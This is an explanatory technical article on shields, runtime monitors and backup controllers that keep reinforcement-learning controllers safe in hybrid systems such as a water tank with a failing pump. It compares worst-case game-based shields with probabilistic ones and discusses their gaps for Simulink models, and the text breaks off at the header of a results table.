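# Shields and runtime monitors for learned controllers in hybrid systems: what they guarantee, and why random failures and Simulink models are hard to cover

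## Learned controllers, hybrid systems and the two claimed gaps

A learned controller gets its behaviour from training, usually by reinforcement learning, rather than from a rule that an engineer wrote. Learned controllers can schedule pumps, steer robots and fly delivery drones, sometimes at lower cost than the rules they replace, but nothing guarantees that they will never do something harmful. Since the 1990s, control engineers have handled this kind of problem by leaving the complex controller unchanged and adding a simpler component that watches the system as it runs and steps in before an unsafe action takes effect. The safety of the whole system then depends on the simpler component and on the model of the machine from which engineers derived it.

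Most of the machines in question are hybrid systems, in which some quantities change continuously, following differential equations, and the system also jumps at discrete moments. In the textbook example of a heated room, the temperature drifts up or down, and the thermostat switches the heater on or off. Blohm, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Uncertainty*, use the standard formal description, the hybrid automaton. It has a finite set of modes, such as heating and cooling. Each mode has a flow, the differential equation that applies there, and an invariant, a condition that must stay true for the system to remain in the mode. Edges lead from one mode to another. Each edge has a guard, which determines when the jump may happen, and a reset, which determines what the jump does to the variables. A state is a mode together with a value for every variable, so a hybrid system nearly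 always has infinitely many states, and no computer can go through them one at a time.

### A tank, a pump and an agent

*Water Distribution System Scheduling Using Reinforcement Learning* is a worked example from MathWorks, the company that makes the modelling software Simulink. A tank with a base of 40 m² and a height of 7 m supplies a town. Every 0.2 hours, a learned controller decides how many of three pumps to run, which gives an inflow of 0, 164, 279 or 344 m³ per hour. Expected demand varies between 28 m³ per hour at night and 450 at the morning peak, with random noise of up to ±25. At that peak, the water level falls by about 2.65 m in an hour even with all three pumps running, so a controller that reacts only when the tank looks low may act too late.

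A stripped-down version is easier to follow by hand. Its numbers are inventions for illustration and describe no real tank.

- The level h, in metres, follows h' = i − d: it rises with the inflow i and falls with the demand d.
- Once an hour the agent picks an inflow i of 0, 1 or 2 m/h and a supply cap s from 0 to 2 m/h in steps of 0.5.
- Demand may vary during the hour, but it never exceeds s.
- The level must stay at or above 1 m. The tank is full at 4 m, and h is now 2.5 m.
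- A failed pump gives no inflow for a whole hour, whatever the agent picked.

The hybrid automaton for this example has two modes, one for a working pump (h' = i − d) and one for a failed pump (h' = −d), plus a clock that triggers a new decision every hour. Because the sample time is fixed, the agent can respond too late to a failure. If it picks i = 2 and s = 2, the pump fails, and the town draws as much water as it is allowed, the damage occurs after 45 minutes, when the level falls below 1 m. The agent can't act again until 15 minutes later, when the level is 0.5 m.

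### Why training is not enough

Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. The usual model of the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has states, actions and a probability for each possible next state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the agent's goal as maximizing the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, can make later rewards count for less.

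That goal does not forbid any behavior. During training, the agent has to try actions whose effects it does not yet know, and some of them will be bad. After training, it follows whatever behavior earned the most reward on average, which can still lead to a rare disaster. In the MathWorks example, the reward subtracts one point per running pump at each step, and ten points if the level comes within 0.1 m of the top or the bottom. One step with a nearly empty tank therefore loses as many points as running one pump for ten steps. If letting the tank run low for one step saves eleven steps of running a pump, the agent earns a higher reward by doing so. With a larger penalty, the agent would have to save more pumping for this to increase its reward, but the reward would still not forbid it.

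The MathWorks model draws the demand and the starting level at random, but its pumps never fail, so the agent is never trained on a failure. MathWorks then checks the trained agent with 30 simulations and plots the reward of each run against that of a simple baseline controller. That is reasonable for a tutorial but would be weak evidence of safety. Even if the level had stayed within bounds in all 30 runs, the chance of a violation per run could still be as high as about 9.5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

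### Monitors, shields and backup controllers

The requirement that h never drops below 1 m is a safety property, which informally means that something bad never happens. Alshiekh and colleagues define a safety property as one where every run that violates it has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. For example, once the level has been at 0.9 m, no later refill undoes the violation. Safety properties can also involve time, such as a rule that a valve, once open, stays open for at least three seconds. "The drone eventually reaches its destination" is not a safety property, because however long the drone has flown, it might still arrive.

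A runtime monitor checks during operation whether a stated condition holds or is about to fail. By itself, it only reports the result. An alarm that rings when h falls below 1 m is a monitor, but it rings too late to prevent the violation. A better monitor for the tank would check at the start of each hour whether, given the agent's choice, any permitted demand could take the level below 1 m before the next decision.

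A shield is a runtime component, computed from a model and a safety property, that blocks or replaces a learned controller's unsafe actions. Alshiekh and colleagues require it to enforce the property and to interfere as little as possible, forbidding an action only if that action could endanger safety. When the tank level is 2.5 m, the agent can choose among 15 pairs of inflow and cap. If the pump may fail in any hour, the three pairs with a cap of 2 are unsafe. The other 12 are safe beyond the coming hour, because in the worst case the level ends that hour at 1 m, and the agent can then set the cap to zero and hold the level there for as long as the pump is out.

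Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two places for a shield. A pre-shield gives the agent the list of 12 safe pairs before it chooses. A post-shield waits for the choice and replaces it if necessary, turning (2, 2) into, say, (2, 1.5). Alshiekh and colleagues call these preemptive and post-posed shielding. Pre-shielding is simple if the learning algorithm has a version that accepts a list of forbidden actions, and awkward otherwise. A post-shield can be added to a finished network that was trained without one. During training, though, replacing an action makes the reward misleading, since the agent picks one action and receives the reward for another. One remedy is to credit the reward to the executed action. Alshiekh and colleagues discuss another, penalizing the action the agent proposed, but they note that even then unsafe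 actions may survive in the final policy. The post-shield therefore has to stay on after training.

A backup controller is a simple, trusted controller that takes over when the learned one may become unsafe. It is part of an older design called Simplex, which Phan, Yang and colleagues (2017) extend to machines with several controllers in *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*. Simplex has an advanced controller that need not be certified, a certified baseline controller, and a certified decision module that switches to the baseline controller if the machine could leave its safe region within the next update period. For the tank, the baseline controller could be as simple as "inflow 2, cap 0". A post-shield is similar, but it usually corrects one action and lets the agent continue, whereas a Simplex decision module gives control to the baseline controller.

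Errors in the model carry over to all of these components. The shield for the tank assumes that the cap limits all outflow. If the tank also leaks, the shield will still approve a cap of 1.5 at a level of 2.5 m. With a failed pump and full demand, the level will then fall below 1 m, even though the computation is correct.

### Two models of the same failure

So far, the pump in the example may fail in any hour. This model is nondeterministic, meaning that it allows several outcomes without assigning them probabilities. A guarantee must hold for every outcome, including one where the pump fails every hour forever. A stochastic model assigns a probability distribution to when the pump breaks down or how long the breakdown lasts, for instance a probability p of failure in each hour.

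The same action can be unsafe in one model and acceptable in the other. At 2.5 m, the pair (2, 2) is unsafe in the nondeterministic model. In the stochastic model, it takes the level below 1 m during the next hour with a probability of at most p, since the town may use less than its full allowance. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much risk the operator tolerates. The pair (0, 2) is unsafe under any sensible tolerance, because full demand would drain the tank too far even if the pump works.

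Könighofer and Bloem's 2025 article uses this kind of component to motivate adding probabilities to the model. Sensors and actuators seldom fail, but the results are sometimes terrible. Leaving their failures out of the model is too optimistic, and assuming that they always fail is too pessimistic to be useful. The worst-case shield for the tank is pessimistic too, since at a level of 1 m it must cut off the town completely, even in hours when the pump turns out to work. If the town must also receive at least 0.5 m/h, no worst-case shield exists. Four failed hours in a row can then take the level from 2.5 m to 0.5 m whatever the agent does, and in a model without probabilities four failures in a row are simply possible, just as one is.

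Worst-case models require no failure statistics, which are often unavailable. A guarantee that holds for every pattern of failures also holds for whatever distribution the real pump follows, but a result computed for one value of p may be useless if p changes as the pump ages.

### Simulink

Simulink is MathWorks' graphical language for modelling and simulating control systems. *SimuAgent* (2026), a paper on a language-model assistant for Simulink, cites a company figure of more than five million engineers who rely on the software for cars, aircraft and energy systems. A model is a diagram of blocks, with lines between their ports that carry continuous or discrete signals. Some blocks do arithmetic, some switch between inputs, and some draw random values from a distribution. Differential equations enter through the Integrator block, whose output is the integral of its input over time. With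 input i − d and initial value 2.5, its output is h. Simulink approximates the integral numerically, according to the block's documentation. The learned controller has its own block, which MathWorks describes on the reference page *RL Agent*. It takes in an observation, a reward and a signal that can end a training episode, and outputs an action. MathWorks warns that, for some types of agent with continuous actions, the block does not enforce the action limits the user has specified, so the user must build them into the rest of the model. A simulation runs the diagram only for selected inputs, and, as Blohm, Schulz and colleagues point out, the meaning of a Simulink model is defined only informally, which leaves little basis for a proof.

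### What the claim says

Shielding was developed by researchers who work with automata and logic, separately from the product engineers among whom Simulink developed. In *Combining Quantitative and Qualitative Analysis for Safe and Resilient Intelligent Hybrid Systems*, a doctoral thesis plan from November 2024, Blohm, Herber and Remke of the University of Münster acknowledge a broad variety of approaches that use shielding or runtime monitoring to keep learning components safe. They write in the related-work section that these approaches "do not directly support Simulink" and do not consider "formal analysis techniques that take stochastic failures and learning into account".

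They cite three works for this. Alshiekh and colleagues (2018) compute shields from a finite, worst-case abstraction of the environment. Phan and colleagues also reason with worst-case bounds, and they test their method on a simulated rover that they programmed in Matlab, the language underneath Simulink. *Shield Synthesis for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Lorber and colleagues, 2020) is a survey, and it fits the claim less well because one of the three types of shield it covers is probabilistic.

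The claim is based on only three papers and takes up two sentences of related work in a thesis plan, so it is not a survey of the field. It is still useful because it names two specific gaps that later work could close. The part about Simulink depends heavily on the word "directly". An engineer can already place a post-shield between the RL Agent block and the rest of the diagram. The block has an optional input that reports the executed action back to the agent, which MathWorks recommends only for off-policy agents because they can learn from actions they did not choose. Another input lets an outside controller override the agent, and MathWorks suggests it for safe learning. Deriving the shield from the Simulink model is harder. Without a method for that, someone has to describe the tank a second time, as a game or a set of equations, and nothing ensures that the second description agrees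 with the diagram.

The part about failures allows at least three readings:

- The broad reading: no shielding or monitoring method handles random failures.
- The hybrid reading: no such method handles random failures in a hybrid system, where differential equations govern what happens between decisions.
- The Simulink reading: no such method handles random failures when it starts from a Simulink model with a learned part.

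The broad reading is the most sweeping of the three and the easiest to refute. A drone on a finite grid with an unreliable sensor would be enough, and the probabilistic shields in the 2020 survey already make this reading doubtful. That example would not refute the hybrid reading, because a finite grid has no differential equations. The Simulink reading is the narrowest, so it is the hardest to refute. A counterexample would need a formal analysis that covers a Simulink model, a learned agent and a failure with a probability distribution. A batch of simulation runs without a statistical guarantee would not count.

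Much also depends on what counts as handling a random failure. In a loose sense every worst-case shield already does so, because its guarantee holds for any distribution of failures that stays within its model. Blohm, Herber and Remke object that worst-case abstractions discard all quantitative information and give overly pessimistic results, and they want methods that use the distribution of failure and repair times. They evidently count a method as handling stochastic failures only if it uses probabilities in its analysis and produces a probability or a bound on one.

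By 2021, Herber had co-written a paper in the worst-case tradition on the formal verification of Simulink models with reinforcement learning agents, and Remke had co-written one on learning optimal decisions for stochastic hybrid systems. Their reference list includes both papers, and the thesis plan proposes to combine the two lines of work.

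## Shields from exact games on finite models

The tank's shield came from a short worst-case calculation by hand. For a model with finitely many states, a computer can do the same kind of worst-case analysis exactly. The computer treats the controller and its surroundings as two players in a game and finds every state from which the controller can avoid losing. Shielding began with this method, and Alshiekh and colleagues brought it to reinforcement learning.

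### From circuits to learning agents

*Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) introduced shields for digital hardware. A chip design can be too complex to verify, and engineers may not have the source code for parts that come from another company. They can still write down the few properties that matter most and generate a small circuit that corrects the design's outputs whenever they would violate one of those properties. The circuit depends only on the properties, so it works with any design.

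Their example is a traffic light where a highway crosses a farm road. The two roads must never both have green, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must be red for a moment before green passes from one road to the other. They planted a bug in the controller that switched green straight to the highway if the last car left the farm road at one rare moment. Testing could easily miss such an error. Their tool took a fraction of a second to produce a shield that enforces all three rules.

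Much of the 2015 paper deals with how the shield should behave after a correction. The shield can't tell which permitted output was intended in place of the wrong one, so it keeps track of all the possibilities. It may deviate from the design for at most k steps. If the design errs again during that time, the shield goes into a fail-safe mode, in which it still enforces the properties but no longer keeps its outputs close to the design's. Tracking all the possibilities takes a lot of computation, and the bound on computing time grows exponentially with the size of the properties.

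A learning agent makes this part easier, because it observes the result of the corrected action and chooses again from there. But Alshiekh and colleagues also had to model the physical surroundings, because whether the tank runs dry depends on how fast water flows in and out. The traffic light needed no such model, since the rules for the crossing concern only signals.

### Working backwards from the unsafe states

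Alshiekh and colleagues explain their method with the example of a 100-liter hot-water tank. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 liters per second, and users draw between 0 and 1 liter per second. The tank must neither overflow nor run dry, and to limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each switch.

1. Turn the safety property into an automaton, a finite set of states with a transition for every combination of observation and action. The limits on the level need only one safe state and one error state. The three-second rule needs more, because whether the valve may close depends on how long it has been open.
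2. Describe the environment as a second automaton, called the abstraction. It must allow everything that the real system can do, and it may allow more. It contains no probabilities.
3. Combine the two, so that each state of the game pairs a state of the property with a state of the environment. For the hot-water tank this gives 602 game states.
4. Let one player choose the actions and the other choose everything the environment leaves open, such as the exact inflow. The controller wins if the play never reaches an error state.
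5. Start from the error states and work backwards, adding every state from which the environment can force its way into the set. Stop when a round adds nothing.

In symbols, let D₀ be the set of unsafe states. Each round computes

Dₖ₊₁ = Dₖ ∪ {g : for every action a, some reply of the environment leads from g into Dₖ}.

Every round but the last adds at least one state, so with finitely many states the process ends. *Synthesising Succinct Strategies in Safety Games* (2014) calls the final set the attractor of the unsafe states. All other states form the winning region W, from which the controller can stay safe whatever the environment does. *The Theory of Universal Graphs for Infinite Duration Games* (2021) characterizes W directly as a greatest fixpoint, the largest set of safe states that the controller can always stay inside. Either way, the computation takes time proportional to the number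 of states plus transitions, because an algorithm needs to process each transition only once.

The shield then allows an action in state g only if every response of the environment leads to a state in W. For the hot-water tank, this rule produces limits that are not in the specification. The valve may not open when the level is above 93 liters, because it must then stay open for three seconds and could let in 6 liters. When the level is low, the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 liters, because the tank can lose 3 liters in three seconds with the valve closed.

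Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, given the abstraction. For each action it blocks, they construct an environment, consistent with the abstraction and everything observed so far, in which the action would lead to a violation with positive probability, whatever the agent did afterwards. The real environment may be less dangerous than the constructed one, and a crude abstraction makes the shield more restrictive than it needs to be.

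### Safety during training

The guarantee follows by induction. The system starts in W, every state in W has at least one action that keeps the system in W, and the shield allows only such actions. This argument doesn't depend on the agent's policy, so it applies to an untrained agent that picks actions at random as well as to a fully trained one. However, the engineers must compute the shield before training begins, so they need the model before the agent has collected any data.

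A pre-shield gives the learning algorithm an environment with the same states and rewards but without the unsafe actions. This environment is still a Markov decision process, so an algorithm that converges to an optimal policy on such processes will converge to the best policy the shield permits. The agent may need to observe the shield's internal state as well as the environment's. In the hot-water tank, for example, the available actions depend on the time since the valve last moved, which an agent can't account for if it observes only the water level.

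With a post-shield, the same result holds only if the rule for replacing actions stays constant over time. Replacement also wastes some of the agent's exploration. To reduce this, Alshiekh and colleagues let the agent submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield executes the first safe one. The agent can then update its estimates for several actions after one step. In a grid world of 15 by 9 cells with a moving opponent, only the agent that ranked three actions and was not penalized for unsafe proposals found the best path. Agents that proposed a single action or were penalized settled on worse paths.

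Their other experiments gave mostly similar results. In a simulation of a car driving around a block, the unshielded agent was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed and learned faster. On the hot-water tank, agents with and without a shield reached an optimal policy, but the shielded ones reached it much sooner. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, where a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out, the shield prevented violations and left the score about the same. A shield can also slow learning. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, visits to unsafe states sometimes help an agent generalize, and a restrictive shield prevents those visits.

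*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* includes an experiment in which a learning agent steers a delivery drone across a grid with buildings. The model assumes that a second drone is trying to cause a collision. The agent receives a reward for reaching the target, a penalty for each violation and a small penalty for each step. The researchers trained it with and without a pre-shield for about 120,000 steps and averaged the results over five runs. On a plot of accumulated violations with a scale up to 1,500, the shielded agent had none. The unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned a similar reward, but it took several times as long and collided along the way.

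The zero follows from the proof, since the simulated world is a grid of the kind the shield's model describes. The runs are more informative about learning speed, although there were only five. Avoiding the other drone was the hard part of the task, and the shield handled it.

### The tank as a game

Treating the second drone as an enemy restricts the delivery drone only slightly, because the delivery drone usually has somewhere else to go. The agent controlling the invented town tank from the previous section has fewer alternatives. A 0.5 m grid from 1 m to 4 m gives the tank seven safe states, and any water above 4 m overflows. Putting a continuous quantity on a grid generally takes some care, but here the worst case always lands on a grid point. Each hour, the agent picks an inflow i and a supply cap s, and then the opponent decides whether the pump works and how much water the town draws,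 up to s.

If the agent may cut the supply to zero, the backward search stops after its first round. A cap of zero holds the level even at 1 m, so that round adds nothing to the unsafe set and all seven levels are winning. At 2.5 m, the shield allows the same 12 pairs as the calculation by hand.

If the town must always be able to draw at least 0.5 m/h, no worst-case shield exists, because the backward search removes every level from the safe set. At 1 m, a failed pump and full demand take the level to 0.5 m whatever the agent does, so the first round removes 1 m from the set. From 1.5 m, the level can fall to 1 m, which is now unsafe, so the second round removes 1.5 m. The search continues up the tank, one level per round.

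| Level | Largest cap allowed if supply may stop | Allowed pairs (i, s) out of 15 | Round that removes the level if s must be at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 1.5 m | 0.5 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 m | 1 | 9 | 3 |
| 2.5 m | 1.5 | 12 | 4 |
| 3 m | 2 | 15 | 5 |
| 3.5 m | 2 | 15 | 6 |
| 4 m | 2 | 15 | 7 |

After seven rounds the winning region is empty. The round in which a state is removed is also the number of consecutive failed hours the opponent needs to win from that state. If each hour fails independently with probability 1 per cent, the probability that a full tank faces failures in all of the next seven hours is 10⁻¹⁴. The game cannot take this probability into account. This is an extreme case of the pessimism that Blohm and colleagues object to, and probabilistic shields are one way to avoid it.

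An engineer can also keep the worst-case method but restrict the opponent, for example by assuming that no outage lasts longer than three hours and that at least one working hour follows each outage. The game then has to count failed hours, so it has 28 states instead of seven, of which 22 are winning. After a working hour the level must be at least 2.5 m, because three failed hours take it down to 1 m. One working hour at full inflow then brings it back up. At 2.5 m the resulting shield allows only two actions, a cap of 0.5 with an inflow of either 1 or 2.

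If outages can last four hours, the winning region is empty again, because the level drops 2 m in four failed hours and rises at most 1.5 m in the working hour between outages. Whether the town can have a shield therefore depends on one number in the model, the longest possible outage, and someone has to justify that number.

### What the guarantee assumes

The proof covers the real machine only under four conditions.

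- The model has finitely many states, and few enough to search. Leaving out features that don't affect safety helps, and *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports methods that handle billions of states. But the count multiplies with every component. Ten tanks with seven levels each already have about 282 million combinations of levels.
- Time passes in steps. The game checks the level only at the end of each hour. If a pump could fail for just the first half of an hour, the choice of inflow 2 and cap 1 at a level of 1 m could take the tank down to 0.5 m and back to 1 m before the next check, and the game would miss the violation.
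- The shield knows the current state. If the gauge reads 2.5 m when the true level is 2 m, the shield will allow a cap of 1.5, and an outage can then take the level to 0.5 m. A cautious shield can allow only those actions that are safe for every state consistent with the reading, but computing good policies under such uncertainty is hard and in some settings undecidable.
- The model is correct. Alshiekh and colleagues count any behavior that the abstraction rules out as a win for the controller, because a shield has to work only in environments that match its model. A side effect of their construction is that once the real system does something "impossible", the shield is in a state where it allows every action.

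The last condition is the most troublesome for a machine whose parts can break, because any failure the modeler left out makes the model wrong.

### Repairing a broken assumption

In work from November 2025, revised in 2026, researchers presented an adaptive shield that changes its specification while the system runs. The specification is written in GR(1), a fragment of temporal logic that combines assumptions about the environment with guarantees the system must meet as long as those assumptions hold. A monitor checks each step against the assumptions. When an assumption fails, a program that learns logical rules from examples weakens it until it fits what has just happened, and a second program solves the game again. If the controller can no longer win, the opponent's winning strategy shows which guarantees can no longer be met, and the learning program weakens those too. The new winning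 region then gives a new shield.

The researchers tested the adaptive shield on Minepump, a standard problem in which a pump must run when the water in a mine is high and must stop when there is methane. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. During the evaluation they did occur together, so the two rules contradicted each other. Over ten training runs, the agent with the adaptive shield complied with the repaired rules in every evaluation episode. An agent with a fixed shield, which let the agent's own choice through whenever the rules conflicted, complied in none. Their average rewards were similar, −765 with the adaptive shield and −747 with the fixed one. A fixed controller built from the repaired rules, with no learning, also complied fully but earned only −1,018.

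The comparison is less lopsided than it looks, because logic alone doesn't determine which of the two conflicting rules should give way. The researchers judged that pumping in methane was the greater danger, so they weakened the pumping rule and scored every agent against the revised rules. The agent with the fixed shield instead kept to the pumping rule and broke the methane rule in every episode, so it scored zero. Water and methane both vary at random in this simulation, but the shield is still a worst-case method and makes no use of the probabilities.

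Minepump had the same problem as the town tank. No controller could meet the added requirement that high water must always clear eventually, because the opponent could keep methane in the mine forever. The game therefore needed the assumption that a methane-free period of two steps always comes eventually. A monitor can't catch a breach of that assumption, because the methane might still clear however long it has lasted.

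In their version of *Seaquest*, the specification assumes that the submarine uses one unit of oxygen per step. In the evaluation, it used two per step once the supply had dropped to 48 of 64 units. The fixed shield, computed from the wrong rate, failed in essentially every episode. The adaptive shield kept the submarine supplied with oxygen in every episode, over five training runs, but to do so it dropped the goal of rescuing divers at the two deepest of four levels. The agent's average reward fell from 225 in training to 59. An agent whose shield had the right rate from the start earned 76.

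The change came early enough for the submarine to surface. By the specification's numbers, a submarine with 48 units left has been diving for at most 17 steps, so surfacing takes at most 34 units even at the doubled rate. If the rate had doubled at 42 units, a submarine that had gone straight down would already have been too deep to get back, and no repair could have saved it. The town tank with the three-hour limit on outages has no such margin. If the level is at 1 m after three failed hours, the shield relies on the pump working in the fourth. If the pump fails again and the town draws its minimum supply, the level falls below 1 m in the same hour that the assumption fails.

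## Shields from computed probabilities of failure

Read broadly, the claim in the 2024 thesis plan is false, because shielding methods that handle random failures had existed for six years. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) used probabilistic model checking, which computes the probability of an event in a Markov decision process, to limit an agent's risk while it learned. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* presents such shields as a middle ground for parts that seldom fail. The town tank's pump is such a part.

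### The risk that an action leaves

A probabilistic shield needs an MDP, a horizon of h steps, and a tolerance ε. It allows an action if, after that action, the smallest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state within the horizon is at most ε. This probability is calculated as if the agent acts as safely as it can from then on, regardless of reward.

The computation runs backwards, as it does for a game. Let xₖ(s) be the smallest probability of reaching an unsafe state from s within k steps. If s is unsafe, xₖ(s) is always 1. For every other state, x₀(s) = 0 and

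xₖ(s) = minₐ Σ P(s, a, s′) · xₖ₋₁(s′),

where P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states s′. The risk of a single action a is the same sum without the minimum, Σ P(s, a, s′) · xₕ₋₁(s′), and the shield compares it with ε. The computing time grows linearly with the number of states, actions and steps. Unlike in a game, each outcome counts only in proportion to its probability.

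This is enough to give the town a shield in the case where no worst-case shield exists, because the town must always be able to draw at least 0.5 m/h. Suppose that the pump fails in any given hour with probability 1 per cent, independently of other hours, and that the town always draws its full cap. At 1 m, a failure in the next hour causes a violation whatever the agent does, so the smallest risk is about 0.01. At 1.5 m it takes two failures in a row, which have a probability of 0.0001, and each further half metre divides the risk by another hundred. At 2.5 m, with a horizon of 20 hours, the 12 pairs of inflow i and cap s have roughly these risks:

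| Cap s | i = 0 | i = 1 | i = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/h | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁸ |
| 1 m/h | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
| 1.5 m/h | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |
| 2 m/h | 1 | 10⁻² | 10⁻² |

With ε = 0.001, the shield allows eight of them, including inflow 2 with a cap of 1.5. If the agent picks that action and the pump fails, the level drops to 1 m, where even the safest action has a risk of 0.01, so none passes the test. A probabilistic shield can let the system reach such a state, unlike a shield from an exact game, so it needs a rule for what to do there. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) uses a pre-shield that offers only the actions with the lowest risk in such states. For the tank, that means full inflow and minimum supply.

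The horizon is finite because, given unlimited time, anything that keeps having a small chance of happening will happen. Seven failed hours in a row defeat even a full tank. With a 1 per cent chance of failure per hour, the average wait for such a run is more than eleven billion years, but its probability over an infinite future is 1. Without a time limit, every level would therefore have a risk of 1, and the shield would be as useless as the one from the game. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests setting the horizon to the length of the mission, the expected battery life or the time that a safety procedure takes.

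### What a little permitted risk buys

The same article tests these shields on a drone that must deliver a package without hitting a building. The world is a grid in which each cell has its own wind direction, and the wind has a 5 per cent probability of pushing the drone in that direction. The researchers computed pre-shields with a horizon of 20 steps and ε set to 0, 0.03 and 0.05, then compared training under each shield with unshielded training over about 400,000 steps.

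A smaller ε meant fewer collisions, as expected. However, agents with ε at 0.03 or 0.05 learned faster and earned more reward than both the unshielded agent and the agent with ε = 0. The unshielded agent settled on the shortest and narrowest route, with a fairly high risk of hitting a building. With ε = 0, the drone had to fly all the way around. The shields with ε at 0.03 or 0.05 left the passage between the buildings open and only made the drone keep slightly further from the walls. This left the agent fewer options to search without removing the good routes. The experiment used one small grid, so its results can't be used to decide how much risk to permit elsewhere.

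Pranger and Könighofer have since made such experiments much easier to set up with their Python library, TempestPy. It takes a safety property, a threshold and a model written in PRISM, a text language for probabilistic systems. It computes the risk of every action once, before training, and attaches the shield to Gymnasium, the interface that many reinforcement learning programs use. TempestPy also accepts stochastic games, in which an opponent makes some of the choices and chance decides the rest. The tank fits this format well because the pump can fail at random while the town, as the opponent, draws water in the worst possible way. The library now has sound algorithms for these games, meaning that the computed risks are correct against the worst opponent.

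One of their tests is a grid with lava and slippery tiles, on which the agent slips north or south with probability 0.1. They trained agents with shield thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 and without a shield, and averaged five runs for each. Both shielded agents earned high rewards early and rarely fell into the lava. The unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward, but it kept falling in until the end of training. The safety property has no time limit, which can work in this test because the task ends when the agent reaches the goal, and the agent can't fall into the lava after that.

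### Small risks add up

The shield tests each action on the assumption that the agent will behave as safely as possible afterwards. But after taking one permitted risk, the agent can take another at the next step, and the shield will test that action on the same assumption.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this with a chain of four steps. At each step the agent may choose action A, which is safe, or action B, which leads to a bad state with probability 0.1. The total probability of a bad state should not exceed 0.1, so the agent can afford B once. If the agent gets through the first step, should the shield allow B at the second? The article considers three answers:

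- Allow it, because the agent could still choose A from now on. This is the ordinary probabilistic shield. An agent that always picks B then reaches a bad state with a probability of 34 per cent.
- Allow it only if the agent has not used B before. This keeps the total within the limit, but such rules tend to be conservative and hard to compute. They also punish the agent for past risks that turned out well.
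- Never allow it. That works in this chain, but in other models it can leave the agent with no action at all.

The article chooses the first answer and acknowledges the cost.

In the tank, a small hourly risk grows considerably over a day. In the version where the agent may cut the supply to zero, the smallest risk at any safe level is 0. At 2.5 m the agent picks inflow 2 and cap 2, and the town draws its full cap. The level stays at 2.5 m if the pump works and falls to 0.5 m if it fails. The risk is exactly 0.01, so the pair passes at ε = 0.01. As long as the pump works, the tank returns to the same state and the pair passes again every hour. Over 20 hours the probability of a violation is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent. An operator who read ε as the risk for the whole period would underestimate it by a factor of about 18.

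*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the same criticism of the 2018 method, which does not formally guarantee that the resulting policy is safe. The criticism also applies to TempestPy. Pranger and Könighofer write that their shields provably enforce a threshold, which is true of each decision taken alone.

### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

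*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that keeping a record of the risks already taken can't solve the whole problem. Heck and colleagues want a shield to be both safe and permissive. A safe shield turns every policy into one whose probability of ever reaching a bad state is at most ν. A permissive shield leaves unchanged every policy that already meets this bound. For ν = 0, the classical shield of Alshiekh and colleagues has both properties. For every ν strictly between 0 and 1, Heck and colleagues prove that there is a five-state MDP without loops for which no shield has both.

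The proof for ν = 0.5 uses a coin toss that sends the agent left or right. On either side, the agent can choose an action that is certainly safe or one that is certainly disastrous. A policy that chooses the disastrous action on only one side fails half the time, which the bound allows. A policy that chooses it on both sides always fails. If the shield blocks the disastrous action on the left, it interferes with the policy that is safe on the right. If the shield allows that action, it must block the disastrous action on the right to stay within the bound, and then it interferes with the policy that is safe on the left. Whether the action is acceptable therefore depends on what the agent would have done if the coin had landed the other way, which no record of the actual run contains.

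So a shield has to assume something about the branches that the run did not take. The optimistic shield of Heck and colleagues assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible there. It adds up the excess risk along the actual run,

Σₖ Pr(run up to step k) · (risk of the choice at step k − smallest risk in that state),

and lets the agent's choices through while this sum is at most ν minus the smallest risk at the start. After that it allows only the safest actions. In the tank with ν = 0.05, the sum after n hours of inflow 2 and cap 2 is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is 4.9 per cent after five hours and would be 5.9 per cent after six, so the shield permits the pair five times and then stops. Here the bound really holds, because a run that survives has only one possible past. With the coin toss it fails, since the sum is 0.5 on either side and the shield lets both disasters through.

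The pessimistic shield assumes the worst about the other branches, so it is always safe but permits very little. In the tank example, it would never allow a cap of 2 with inflow 2, because at any tank level the agent could still drain the tank on purpose in a later hour.

Heck and colleagues' main proposal lies between the two. It starts with the classical shield, which here allows only the safest actions, and goes through a log of what the agent did or wanted to do. Each entry pairs a history with a choice, and the method adds it to the permitted behavior only if the worst policy that the enlarged shield allows still stays within ν. Every shield along the way is safe, and the sequence approaches a "saturated" shield, one that could not allow any further policy without becoming unsafe. In the coin example, the shield permits disaster on whichever side comes first in the log. The order of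 the log therefore matters, and adding a useless entry early can leave too little room under ν for a useful one later.

The procedure also works during training, provided the shield changes only between episodes. If it changes after every step, it can allow unsafe policies again, even though each version of the shield is safe by itself.

Heck and colleagues tested the shields with three kinds of agent, including a greedy one that ignores safety, on a small corridor, two drone grids and a model of a device that manages its power. The table shows some of the greedy agent's results. Each cell gives the probability of reaching a bad state and, in brackets, the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed. The per-step shield limits how far an action's risk may exceed the smallest risk of any action in that state.

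| Model and bound ν | No shield | Classical shield | Per-step shield | Shield built from a log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
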